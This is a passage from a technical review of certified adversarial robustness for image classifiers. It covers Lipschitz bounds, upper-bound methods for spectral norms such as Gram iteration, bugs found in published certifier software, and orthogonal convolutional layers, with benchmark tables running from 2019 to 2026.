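Adversarial training turns out to penalise a local constant of this kind. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2020), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, prove the connection for attacks that try to move the scores as far as possible. Let J be the network's Jacobian at an image x, and let the attacker add a change εv, where v has length 1. If the change is too small to switch any ReLU on or off, the scores move by exactly εJv. The largest movement over all v is ε‖J‖. Training against the worst change therefore means minimising

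classification loss + λε‖J‖,

averaged over the training images, where λ is the weight given to the attack.

To find the worst v, each step of projected gradient descent multiplies v by J on the forward pass through the network and by the transpose of J on the backward pass, then rescales the result to length ε. With a very large step size, the gradient outweighs the previous position, so the step is one round of power iteration on J. The same argument holds, with a different norm of J, for attacks that limit the change to each colour value.

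The theorem covers only tiny changes to the image, and ordinary adversarial training chooses changes that increase the classification error rather than changes that move the scores in any direction. Roth and colleagues therefore tested the connection experimentally. They trained a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in four ways: normally, with ordinary adversarial training, with a penalty on the Jacobian's norm at each image, and with Yoshida and Miyato's penalty on the norms of the layers. They tuned the two penalties so that each reduced accuracy on unaltered images about as much as adversarial training did.

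| Training | Accuracy on unchanged images | Robustness under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5 | low |
| Adversarial | 83.6 | much higher |
| Penalty on the Jacobian at each image | 84.6 | equal to adversarial training |
| Penalty on the layer norms | 81.5 | little better than ordinary |

The penalty on the layers lowered ordinary accuracy by 12 points and added almost no robustness. It also barely changed the singular values of the Jacobians at test images, while adversarial training and the Jacobian penalty lowered them considerably. For all four networks, adversarial changes aligned strongly with the directions that the Jacobian stretched most. This supports the view that amplification explains adversarial examples, provided that amplification means amplification by the whole network at the attacked image.

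An attacker starts from a real image and can make only a small change, so only the network's steepness near real images matters. Roth and colleagues found that adversarial training and the Jacobian penalty enlarged the regions around test images in which few ReLUs switch, but had no effect around random points far from any image. A penalty on the layer norms lowers the bound on steepness everywhere, including between classes, where a good classifier should be steep.

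The experiment is less conclusive about layer norms in general. The small network used batch normalisation, and Yoshida and Miyato's method penalises the norm of the flattened kernel rather than the norm of the convolution itself. Araujo and colleagues included batch normalisation in their penalty and found clearly lower Jacobian norms at CIFAR-10 test images, even without adversarial training. A penalty on the layers can therefore lower the local Lipschitz constants if batch normalisation cannot cancel its effect.

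A small Jacobian at an image does not guarantee robustness, because the network may become steep a short distance away. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant within a chosen distance ε of an image. Using this local bound in the certified radius formula gives a valid guarantee as long as the resulting radius is no larger than ε. At every distance the paper tested, a network trained with a Jacobian penalty had smaller local bounds than an ordinary network, and attacks on it failed more often. The product bound of 236.4, which the paper calls trivial, is the same at every image.

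Normalisation can make a network's worst-case sensitivity far greater than its typical sensitivity. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) proves that the Lipschitz constant of such a network can grow exponentially with depth. In a two-dimensional experiment with rotations as weights, a specially constructed pair of inputs moved apart at this rate, but random nearby pairs did not, even at the 95th percentile. Rotations preserve lengths, so the weight matrices did not cause the growth. Random pairs are a poor test of robustness to an attacker, who searches for the worst direction near an image, and the experiment leaves open whether real images lie near points where the network is this sensitive.

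### Tests without batch normalisation or with the total weight held fixed

Some recent experiments use simpler networks, which avoids part of the confusion over batch normalisation. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) compares two fully connected networks that both classify about 45 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, one with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,618.8. The network with the smaller bound kept more of its accuracy as the attacks grew stronger. The trade-off that complicates Araujo and colleagues' results can't explain this difference, because the two networks are equally accurate on ordinary images. But they were also trained differently, the first using the optimiser Muon with a cap on the singular values and the second using AdamW with weight decay. The bounds also differ by a factor of 500, so the comparison provides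 little evidence about the modest reductions that a penalty usually achieves.

*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) changes the distribution of a layer's singular values while holding the sum of their squares fixed. Under this constraint, a penalty on the plain sum of the singular values favours a few large ones over many small ones. For example, a layer with 100 singular values of 1 and a layer with four of 5 have the same sum of squares, but their plain sums are 100 and 20. Both layers stretch a typical random change equally, but the second stretches the worst change five times as much.

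As the penalty grew, accuracy under attack fell sharply. Weight decay or a general shrinking of the weights cannot explain this, because the weights' overall size stayed the same. Concentrating the weights in other ways, by forcing layers to have low rank or setting whole rows of their matrices to zero, had the same effect. This is the most direct evidence here that a layer's largest singular value matters separately from its overall size, although a layer with only a few strong directions may also learn different features.

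## 2023–2026: Upper bounds that a guarantee can rely on

A training penalty works about as well with a layer norm that is 1 per cent too low as with the exact value, but a guarantee can fail. The certified radius is the gap between the top two scores divided by √2 times the Lipschitz constant, so a constant that is too small gives a radius that is too large. For example, a network that maps a number x to the two scores x and −x has a Lipschitz constant of √2. At x = 1 the gap is 2 and the certified radius is 1, which is exactly the distance to the point where the label changes. If the constant is 1 per cent too low, the radius comes out as 1.01, and a change of −1.005 lies within it but flips the label. If the constant is 1 per cent too high, the radius shrinks to 0.99 and the guarantee still holds.

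These errors multiply along with the layer norms. If eight norms are each 3 per cent too low, the certified radius is 28 per cent too large. The radius is usually still valid, because the product bound tends to overestimate the network's true Lipschitz constant by much more than that, but the calculation no longer proves it.

### Approaching the norm from above

Power iteration approaches the spectral norm of a matrix W from below. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that approaches it from above.

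The method starts from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This also equals the square root of the sum of its squared singular values, so it is never below the largest one. To tighten this bound, the method replaces W with its Gram matrix WᵀW, whose singular values are the squares of those of W. Squaring again and again makes the largest singular value dominate the rest. After t steps, the Frobenius norm of the current matrix, reduced by a root of order 2^t, gives

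‖W‖ ≤ (σ1^p + σ2^p + …)^(1/p), with p = 2^(t+1).

For W = diag(2, 1), the successive matrices are diag(2, 1), diag(4, 1) and diag(16, 1). Their Frobenius norms are √5, √17 and √257, which give the bounds √5, the square root of √17 and the fourth root of √257. Power iteration from (1, 1) passes through (1, 1), (4, 1) and (16, 1), and measures how much W stretches each vector.

| Steps | Gram iteration | Power iteration |
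|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.236 | 1.581 |
| 1 | 2.031 | 1.955 |
| 2 | 2.001 | 1.997 |
| 3 | 2.000002 | 1.9998 |

A Gram step costs more than a round of power iteration, because it multiplies two matrices instead of a matrix and a vector. But ten Gram steps raise WᵀW to the 512th power, which takes power iteration 512 rounds. Delattre and colleagues compared the two on random matrices with 2,000 rows and 1,000 columns:

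| Method | Average relative error | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Power iteration, 10 rounds | −3.3% | 1.1 ms |
| Power iteration, 100 rounds | −0.14% | 10.3 ms |
| Power iteration, 1,000 rounds | −0.0002% | 104 ms |
| Gram iteration, 10 steps | +0.0007% | 1.8 ms |
| Gram iteration, 12 steps | +0.0000000004% | 2.1 ms |

Computing all the singular values took 1.47 seconds.

Gram iteration converges most slowly when the singular values are equal. With 64 equal singular values, the bound starts at 8 times the largest singular value and falls to 2.83 times after one step, 1.067 times after five and 1.002 times after ten. Eventually each step only halves the error. This matters for robust networks because Parseval training and its successors are designed to make the singular values equal.

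The numbers also grow very fast. A matrix with norm 10 has norm 10⁶⁴ after six steps, too large for the 32-bit numbers that neural networks commonly use. The algorithm therefore divides the matrix by its Frobenius norm before each step and corrects for these divisions at the end.

### Gram iteration for circular padding

The full matrix of a convolutional layer is too large to square. For circular padding and a stride of one, Delattre and colleagues therefore compute the small matrices F(ω1, ω2) as in the Fourier algorithm, run Gram iteration on all of them in parallel and take the largest result. With 64 channels on a 56 by 56 grid, there are 3,136 of these matrices, each 64 by 64.

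They then multiplied the layer bounds together for whole networks trained on ImageNet. The table gives the ratio of each product to the product obtained with 100 rounds of power iteration on the zero-padded convolutions.

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet18 | ResNet152 | Time for ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gram iteration | 1.14 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 0.26 s |
| Fourier algorithm (Sedghi and colleagues) | 1.14 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 725 s |
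| Four rearrangements (Singla and Feizi) | 23.9 | 87.9 | 84,000 | 2.05 s |
| LipBound (Araujo and colleagues) | 4.9 × 10⁹ | 3.0 × 10¹⁰ | 2.9 × 10⁹⁶ | 0.12 s |
| Power iteration on the convolution | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.01 s |

Gram iteration matches the exact Fourier algorithm and is nearly 2,800 times as fast on ResNet152. LipBound loses accuracy when a layer has many output channels. For the last layer of ResNet18, which has 512, it gives a bound of 57.3 on a norm of about 7.4.

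Loose bounds also affect training. Delattre and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on every convolution whose estimated norm exceeded 1. With Gram iteration, the norms reached the target and accuracy was 93.5 per cent, against 93.3 without a penalty. LipBound pushed some norms far below the target, and accuracy fell to 90.7 per cent. Training with the better bound was slower, and a pass through the training images took 31.9 seconds instead of 11.4.

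For a zero-padded layer, however, these figures are not guaranteed upper bounds. In one ResNet18 layer with 128 channels, Gram iteration gave 4.39, while power iteration on the zero-padded layer reached 4.41. Power iteration approaches the true norm from below, so the norm is at least 4.41, apart from rounding. The paper's table therefore contradicts its claim that the new bound was above the reference in every layer.

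### Extending the bound to zero padding

Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024), in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, closed this gap in two ways. One is to bound the norm of a zero-padded layer by the largest norm of F over all frequencies. Gram iteration covers only the frequencies on an n by n grid, so its result needs the same kind of grid correction as LipBound.

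The correction applies to the squared Frobenius norm after the last Gram step, and each step doubles the degree of that function, so it can vary faster between grid points. But the final root shrinks the correction again. For a kernel of degree d (1 for a 3 by 3 kernel) and p = 2^(t+1) as before, the bound is

‖T‖ ≤ (1 − 2pd/n)^(−1/p) · B,

where T is the matrix of the zero-padded layer and B is the largest Gram bound on the grid. On a 224 by 224 grid, the correction rises slightly, from 1.009 with no Gram steps to 1.013 after five. The part of the error that shrinks is the overestimate in B, which for 64 equal singular values falls from a factor of 8 to 1.067. Too many steps would make 2pd/n exceed 1, and the formula would break down. A finer grid solves this, because the symbol does not depend on the size of the image.

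The theorem as printed has pd/n where the formula above has 2pd/n. The proof applies the grid theorem to a function of degree pd but leaves out the factor of 2 that the theorem requires. The same slip invalidates a companion theorem, which bounds a large layer with circular padding from a smaller grid. Consider this kernel:

```
 1  0  -1
 0  0   0
-1  0   1
```

Its norm on an 8 by 8 image with circular padding is 4. The printed formula gives 3.67 from a 6 by 6 grid with no Gram steps, while the corrected one gives 5.20. The two corrections differ by less than 1 per cent on the 224 by 224 grid, even after five steps, so the mistake matters mainly on coarse grids.

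The other method works on the kernel itself. Widom's identity shows that multiplying zero-padded matrices drops the terms that cross the edge, so TᵀT is not exactly Toeplitz. Delattre and colleagues therefore pad the input widely enough for the layer to keep every nonzero output. The extra outputs can only raise the norm, and the enlarged layer's Gram matrix is exactly Toeplitz, with a kernel equal to the original convolved with its own mirror image. After t repetitions of this step, summing the absolute weights for each channel and taking the 2ᵗ-th root of the largest sum gives an upper bound on the original layer's norm.

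For (−1, 2, −1), the absolute weights add up to 4. One step gives (1, −4, 6, −4, 1), whose absolute weights add up to 16, and the square root is again 4. The true norm for an input of four samples is 3.62. Because the bound does not use the image size, it converges to the maximum of the symbol. The paper states that it converges to the norm of the particular layer, but the two values are nearly equal only on large images.

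In tests on random 3 by 3 kernels with up to 32 channels and 32 by 32 images, this second method came closest to the norm of the explicit matrix, while 100 rounds of power iteration underestimated it. However, the kernel nearly doubles in width at each step, so a 3 by 3 kernel grows to 129 by 129 after six steps.

With a tighter bound, layers also need less shrinking to keep each one's Lipschitz constant at 1. Delattre and colleagues used three Gram steps instead of Prach and Lampert's looser rescaling. In a 27-layer network, this raised accuracy on unchanged CIFAR-10 images from 71.1 to 72.4 per cent and certified accuracy at a radius of 0.141 from 62.8 to 63.5 per cent.

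### The tensor norm

Gram iteration for circular padding has to store a matrix for every frequency. The bound that improves on Singla and Feizi's four rearrangements needs only the weights. It is based on the kernel's tensor norm ‖K‖σ, the largest magnitude obtainable by multiplying the weights by four unit vectors, two for the channels and two for the kernel's rows and columns. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* proves that for a kernel K of height h and width w and a stride of one,

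‖K‖σ ≤ ‖W‖ ≤ √(hw) · ‖K‖σ,

with zero or circular padding and images of any size.

The upper bound comes from looking at one frequency. A wave at that frequency takes h values of magnitude 1 down the rows of the kernel and w across its columns. These values form two vectors with norms √h and √w. Dividing each vector by its norm gives a unit vector, so the definition of ‖K‖σ bounds the result. The lower bound holds because ‖K‖σ never exceeds the norm of the flattened kernel.

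The upper bound is therefore at most √(hw) times the true value, a factor of 3 for a 3 by 3 kernel. A single-channel kernel that copies its input reaches this worst case. The bound is exact for a single-channel 3 by 3 kernel with nine equal weights and for every 1 by 1 kernel. For strides greater than 1, the theorem uses a rearranged kernel and a smaller factor.

For random kernels, the tensor bound is much closer to the norm than in the worst case. With 64 input and 64 output channels, it exceeded the norm by 4 per cent for 3 by 3 kernels and by 13 per cent for 7 by 7 kernels, while the best of Singla and Feizi's four rearrangements exceeded the norm by 65 and 160 per cent. For the 3 by 3 layers of a trained ResNet18, the tensor bound was between 1.01 and 1.43 times the norm, and the four rearrangements gave between 1.12 and 2.15 times. The tensor bound was looser for the first layer, which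 has a 7 by 7 kernel, at 1.82 times the norm.

An extension of power iteration computes ‖K‖σ by improving one of the four vectors at a time while holding the others fixed. As with ordinary power iteration, one round per training step is enough. A pass through CIFAR-100 with a ResNet18 took 141.0 seconds without a penalty, 143.6 with the tensor bound as a penalty, and 242.5 with LipBound. Gram iteration ran out of memory. The tensor-bound penalty raised accuracy on unchanged images from 73.8 to 75.0 per cent. The paper reports no adversarial attacks or robustness certificates.

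A certificate could not safely use the computed number. The theorem gives an upper bound if ‖K‖σ is exact, but the algorithm approaches it from below and may stop at a local maximum. The four rearrangements have the same weakness when power iteration computes their norms. For a random layer with 512 channels, 3 by 3 kernels and a stride of four, the computed bound after 150 rounds was 89.98, below the true norm of 90.12. With that stride the patches don't overlap and the exact bound equals the true norm, so any underestimate of the bound falls below the norm. Running Gram iteration on the rearranged matrices would avoid the problem.

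### Unsound certificates in published software

Mistakes in a program can invalidate a guarantee even when the theorem is correct and the algorithm is good. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) examined the software that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson published in 2021 for globally robust networks. The software estimates layer norms by power iteration and uses them to certify individual predictions. Tobler and colleagues found that it could certify predictions that were easy to overturn.

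The most striking failure came from the step that rescales the vector to length 1 after each round. To avoid dividing by zero, the program adds one billionth to the length before dividing. This is harmless with ordinary weights, but if a layer consists of a single weight of 0.00001, one round reduces the vector's length to a tenth of a billionth. The added number is ten times that length, so the rescaled vector is much too short. The program estimated this layer's norm as 0.0000094.

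Tobler and colleagues exploited the error with an ordinary MNIST classifier that had 98.45 per cent accuracy and no special robustness. They repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. Because ReLU preserves positive scaling, the two changes cancel and leave the network's robustness unchanged. The program's estimate of the Lipschitz constant nevertheless fell sharply, and the program reported that 98.42 per cent of the 10,000 test digits were both correctly classified and certified at a radius of 1.58. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the certified digits. More rounds of power iteration would not have helped, since the fault was in the rescaling.

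Another bug was in how the program handled ties. When checking whether another label could overtake the winning one, the program excluded every label that had the winning score. If all the scores were equal, it had no labels left to check and certified the prediction at any radius, although the smallest change to the input could alter it. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input whose scores are all zero. Tobler and colleagues found such inputs for networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

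### Rounding errors and a verified certifier

The same software also failed because of floating-point rounding. Tobler and colleagues built a network with one input x and the scores wx and −wx, where w is about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, close to the smallest positive number that the 32-bit format stores at full precision. The predicted label changes at x = 0, but the program rounded the Lipschitz bound to zero, so it certified every prediction at every radius.

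Gram iteration has a subtler version of this problem. Its result is always an upper bound in exact arithmetic, but after a dozen steps the overestimate can be smaller than the rounding error, which for 32-bit numbers begins around the seventh significant digit. The computed value may then fall just below the true norm unless the program adds a safety margin.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks mathematical proofs about the code. It stores numbers as exact fractions. To keep the fractions from growing longer, it cuts each entry to 16 decimal places after every Gram step, computes how much this could have lowered the norm, and adds that amount back. To find √x, it repeatedly averages a guess r with x/r. The average is never below √x, so stopping early can only overestimate the root, which is safe for an upper bound. The proof assumes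 a few standard facts about matrices, such as the Frobenius norm being at least the spectral norm, and Dafny checks the rest.

The certifier also uses a slightly sharper radius formula. It replaces √2 times the last layer's norm with the length of the difference between the two rows of weights that produce the competing scores. This length is never larger, and it directly measures how fast one score can gain on the other.

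The networks in the next table were trained for certification with the method of Leino and colleagues. The last two columns give the percentage of test images with a certificate at the stated radius, whether or not the label was correct.

| Dataset | Radius | Time to compute the bounds | Verified certifier | Original software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 17 minutes | 95.74 | 95.76 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 20 minutes | 83.65 | 83.70 |
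| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 19 hours | 46.12 | 46.42 |

The verified program certifies almost as many predictions as the original, so the proof reduces the certified radius very little. Once the bounds are computed, each certificate takes about 8 milliseconds. On CIFAR-10, only 35.95 per cent of the images were both correctly classified and certified, while the best unverified result for more advanced networks at the same radius was 78.1 per cent. Much of that difference comes from the architecture, because the verified certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, not convolutional ones.

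Even this proof leaves a gap, because it assumes the network itself computes with exact numbers, whereas a network in use rounds its scores at every layer.

Some recent certificates still depend on less secure assumptions about layer norms. Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, combine spectrally normalised convolutions with random noise inside the network. Their certificate requires each normalised convolution to have a norm of at most 1. If the normalisation divides by an estimate from a few rounds of power iteration, as is common, the norm can be slightly above 1. A larger problem is that they bound each block's Lipschitz constant by 2, state that a stack of blocks also has a constant of at most 2, and use this to certify a radius of a quarter of the gap. The bound on the stack does not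 follow, because the constants multiply, so the bounds on ten blocks guarantee only a constant of at most 1,024.

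## 2019–2026: Convolutional layers built so that no change grows

If no layer can enlarge a change, neither can the whole network, however deep it is. Since 2019, several groups have designed convolutional layers with this property. The product bound is then 1, and the certified radius is the gap between the top two scores, divided by √2. Training can then be used to widen this gap.

Brau and colleagues illustrate the difference with one CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary ResNet-56 gives the correct label a lead of 10.2, but a change of length 0.07 in a well-chosen direction removes it. By the radius formula, the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least 103. For the same photograph, a network with a constant of 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24, more than three times the length of that change, even though this radius corresponds to a lead of only 0.34.

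### Why all the singular values should equal one

A layer with spectral norm 1 can still shrink most changes. If each of eight layers halves a change, only 1/256 of it remains. The guarantee still holds, because it only limits growth, but the gap between scores suffers. The scores of a cat and a dog can differ only if the differences between their pictures survive all the layers. Training suffers too, because gradients pass backwards through the transposes of the same matrices and shrink by the same factors. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) therefore sets every singular value to 1.

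They also show that dividing a matrix by its norm can steer training towards layers with unequal singular values. Suppose the aim is to maximise 2a + b, where a and b are a layer's singular values and neither may exceed 1. The best choice is a = b = 1. Each training step adds twice as much to a as to b, and dividing both by the larger one then brings the norm back to 1. The process settles at a = 1 and b = 0.5, where both grow by the same proportion. Clipping any singular value above 1 back to 1 would have reached a = b = 1. When Li and colleagues trained a real convolutional layer with such a division, many of its singular values fell to almost zero.

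ReLU also loses changes wherever its input is negative. Li and colleagues instead use an activation called MaxMin, which sorts each pair of inputs with the larger first. It only rearranges numbers, so a small change keeps its length. MaxMin also tightens the product bound. The ReLU network for |x| in the first section had a product bound of 2, although its true constant is 1. With MaxMin, a network can turn x into (x, −x)/√2, sort the pair into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, subtract the second number from the first and divide by √2. Both linear layers have norm 1, so the product bound equals the true constant of 1.

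### What orthogonality demands of a kernel

With circular padding, a layer's singular values are those of its symbol F(ω1, ω2) at the frequencies that fit on the grid. The layer is orthogonal exactly when F is unitary at each of these frequencies, so that F preserves the length of every complex vector. If a layer has fewer output than input channels, F must map some directions to zero and can preserve lengths only in the directions orthogonal to them.

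A single channel leaves almost no freedom, since |f| must equal 1 at every frequency. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) states that only kernels with a single nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1, preserve all lengths. Such a kernel shifts the image and may flip its sign. Other kernels fail because a length-preserving kernel must be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. If a kernel has two or more nonzero weights, some shift makes it overlap its copy in just one place, so their dot product is a single nonzero term with nothing to cancel it.

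This argument requires an image at least 2k − 1 pixels wide for a kernel of width k. The theorem as printed sets no minimum size, so it is slightly too strong. For example, on a circle of four samples, the weights (1, 1, 1, −1)/2 also preserve the length of every input.

Zero padding is even more restrictive. Take a one-dimensional kernel with three weight matrices A₋₁, A₀ and A₁. If the layer is orthogonal, each output position must satisfy an equation of the same form:

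- in the middle, A₋₁A₋₁ᵀ + A₀A₀ᵀ + A₁A₁ᵀ = I
- at one edge, A₀A₀ᵀ + A₁A₁ᵀ = I
- at the other edge, A₋₁A₋₁ᵀ + A₀A₀ᵀ = I

Adding the two edge equations and subtracting the middle one leaves A₀A₀ᵀ = I, so the other two matrices are zero. Li and colleagues conclude that an orthogonal convolution with zero padding can only have a kernel of size 1, and they use circular padding instead. With zero padding, a certificate would remain valid if F is unitary at every frequency, on or off the grid, because the largest norm of F still bounds the layer's norm. Some inputs would just lose part of their norm at the edges.

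### The Cayley transform, one frequency at a time

In 1846 Arthur Cayley published a formula that produces orthogonal matrices from skew-symmetric ones, which change sign when transposed. For any square matrix W, the matrix A = W − Wᵀ is skew-symmetric, and

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

is orthogonal. The inverse always exists, because the eigenvalues of A are imaginary and so never equal −1. Transposing swaps I − A and I + A, and since the two commute, everything in QᵀQ cancels to leave I.

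The convolutional layer in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform* (Trockman and Kolter, 2021) stores unconstrained kernel weights and computes their symbol F at each frequency by Fourier transform. It then forms A = F − F*, where F* is the conjugate transpose of F, and applies the Cayley transform to A to get a unitary matrix Q. The layer takes the Fourier transform of its input, multiplies each frequency by the corresponding Q and transforms the result back. It is orthogonal whatever values gradient descent gives the stored weights.

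A single-channel kernel on a circle of four samples is small enough to follow by hand. Take (−1/4, 0, 1/4), for which A = i sin(ω):

| Frequency ω | A | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| π/2 | i | −i |
| π | 0 | 1 |
| 3π/2 | −i | i |

Every Q has magnitude 1. Transforming Q back gives a weight of −1/2 for the sample on the right and 1/2 for each of the other three. These are the weights (1, 1, 1, −1)/2 from the exception above, up to a shift. The kernel now has four nonzero weights instead of two, which makes it as wide as the signal. On a longer signal, the same four weights would stretch some waves by a factor of 1.33. The weights are therefore orthogonal for only one image size, and the layer must recompute Q for any other.

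Kernels as large as the image take a lot of computation to apply directly, so the layer multiplies in the frequency domain instead. Brau and colleagues point out that each layer still needs one Fourier transform and one inverse transform after training, even though the network can then store the matrices Q. During training, the layer must also invert a matrix at every frequency, though conjugate symmetry cuts the number of inversions by about half.

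As Luo and colleagues note, the formula also cannot produce orthogonal matrices that have −1 as an eigenvalue. For two channels and a real A, for example, Q is a rotation whose angle approaches 180 degrees as the entries of A grow, but never reaches it.

### BCOP: large kernels from small orthogonal pieces

The method of Li and colleagues, block convolution orthogonal parameterisation (BCOP), keeps the kernel small. Its building block uses a projector P, a symmetric matrix with P² = P, which splits the vector of channel values at each position into two perpendicular parts. The layer leaves one part in place and moves the other by one position:

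y(j) = P x(j) + (I − P) x(j − 1).

At frequency ω the symbol is P + e^(−iω)(I − P). It leaves Px unchanged and multiplies the perpendicular part, (I − P)x, by e^(−iω), which has magnitude 1, so the length of x stays the same at every frequency.

For example, let P replace each of two channels by their average, and feed in a signal x in the first channel with zeros in the second. The outputs are (x(j) + x(j − 1))/2 and (x(j) − x(j − 1))/2. A single-channel blur has to shrink rapid ripples, but this layer loses nothing because the first output channel blurs the signal and the second records the detail that the blur removes.

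Composing two orthogonal layers gives another orthogonal layer, whose kernel is the convolution of the two kernels, with matrix products in place of products of numbers. BCOP builds a 3 by 3 kernel this way, combining an orthogonal mixing of the channels with two vertical pieces and two horizontal ones. After training, the network can store the combined kernel and run it as an ordinary convolution.

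BCOP computes P from unconstrained weights by repeating the Parseval networks' update 20 times with β = ½, then multiplying the result by its own transpose. With β this large, the first four updates raise a singular value of 0.5 to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999.

One obstacle is that gradual training cannot change how many independent channel combinations P keeps in place, because that number must be whole. In one dimension, with 64 channels and kernels of width 3, the orthogonal kernels form 258 separate families, and training would stay in the one where it started. BCOP always keeps half of the combinations in place. Li and colleagues prove that doubling the number of channels then lets BCOP represent everything the other choices could, although this requires four times as many weights.

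BCOP outperformed division by the norm on CIFAR-10, using the same four convolutional layers and certifying predictions at a radius of 36/255, or 0.141. BCOP classified 72.2 per cent of unchanged images correctly and certified 58.3 per cent, against 67.5 and 53.6 per cent for division. Projected gradient descent at that radius reduced BCOP's accuracy to 64.1 per cent, so its true accuracy under attack lies between 58.3 and 64.1 per cent. A BCOP training step took 0.138 seconds, compared with 0.041 for an unconstrained network, but the extra work does not grow with image size. Trockman and Kolter certified slightly more images, 59.2 per cent.

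### Other constructions

Most later designs change how the layer becomes orthogonal, or relax the requirement:

- Skew orthogonal convolution, from Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions*, applies the exponential series I + A + A²/2 + … of a skew-symmetric convolution A. It costs several convolutions for every input, and it also works with zero padding, since A stays skew-symmetric.
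- The almost-orthogonal layers of Prach and Lampert rescale each input channel by a bound computed from the kernel's overlaps with itself. This is cheap and keeps the norm at or below 1 with either kind of padding, but the singular values need not equal 1.
- Block reflector layers (2025) reverse the sign of some channel combinations at each frequency and leave the perpendicular ones alone. They need Fourier transforms but invert smaller matrices than the Cayley transform does, and their designers pad with zeros.
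- Adaptive orthogonal convolution, from *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025), combines a BCOP kernel with one whose patches do not overlap. It handles longer strides and takes at most 1.13 times as long as an ordinary convolution, but still needs circular padding to be exactly orthogonal at stride one.

The restriction on zero padding does not apply to the skew-symmetric method because its final matrix is not Toeplitz. Each multiplication by A drops whatever crosses the edge, so outputs near the edge use slightly different weights from those in the middle.

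Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025) reported the running time for adaptive orthogonal convolution in *Orthogonium*, a software library that collects these layers. By computing singular values and Jacobians in their tests, they found that a published activation function had a Lipschitz constant of √2 instead of 1. Ten such activations in a row would make a certified radius 32 times too large.

### Certified accuracy from 2019 to 2026

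The next table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that each network classifies correctly, both without a guarantee and with a certified radius of at least the stated size. Li and colleagues report the BCOP figures, and Hu and colleagues report the rest. A change of length 0.141 can move one colour value by 36 brightness steps, or each of the image's 3,072 values by about two thirds of a step.

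| Network | Year | No change | 0.141 | 0.282 | 0.424 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCOP | 2019 | 72.2 | 58.3 | – | – |
| Cayley | 2021 | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| Skew orthogonal | 2021 | 76.3 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 |
| Almost-orthogonal | 2022 | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| LiResNet | 2023 | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| Block reflector | 2025 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
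| Block reflector, generated images | 2025 | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, larger, generated images | 2026 | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Better orthogonal layers may not explain the progress, because the networks also differ in size, training and data. Among the networks of 59 to 83 million weights that Hu and colleagues list, all trained with generated images, the choice of layer makes little difference. Seven types of layer reach between 76.4 and 78.3 per cent at a radius of 0.141. The Cayley layer, which reached 61.4 per cent in its older network, reaches 77.7 per cent in this list.

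Two of the seven are not orthogonal by construction. One guarantees only that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1, and it reaches 76.8 per cent. The other has no built-in limit on its Lipschitz constant. Like LiResNet, it estimates a Lipschitz bound by power iteration and penalises it, and it reaches 78.1 per cent. Trockman and Kolter had already doubted that orthogonality itself helped, but Hu and colleagues report that several kinds of layer that can become orthogonal but are not forced to end up nearly orthogonal after training. Near-orthogonality may therefore be useful even if enforcing exact orthogonality is not.

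In 2021, *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions* described earlier deterministic methods as unable to scale to ImageNet. The usual alternative was randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. Its guarantees hold only with high probability, and each one requires thousands of runs of the network. The next table shows what Lipschitz networks have since achieved on ImageNet. The table uses separately trained networks for each radius.

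| Network | Weights | Trained for 0.141: no change | Certified | Trained for 1: no change | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| Block reflector | 86 million | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – |
| Block reflector, generated images | 86 million | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

LipNeXt certifies the most images at both radii. But at the smaller radius, it is only half a percentage point ahead of a block reflector network that was trained with generated images and has less than a twentieth as many weights. At radius 1, it leads a network about a fortieth of its size by 8 points.

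### LipNeXt and what is left of convolution

In LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues replace learned spatial kernels with shifts, reasoning that a single-channel kernel can preserve lengths only by shifting the image. Each block adds a learned number at every position and mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix R. It then shifts a quarter of the mixed channels by one pixel, a sixteenth in each of the four directions, leaves the other three quarters in place, and undoes the mixing with Rᵀ. Finally, it applies another orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels.

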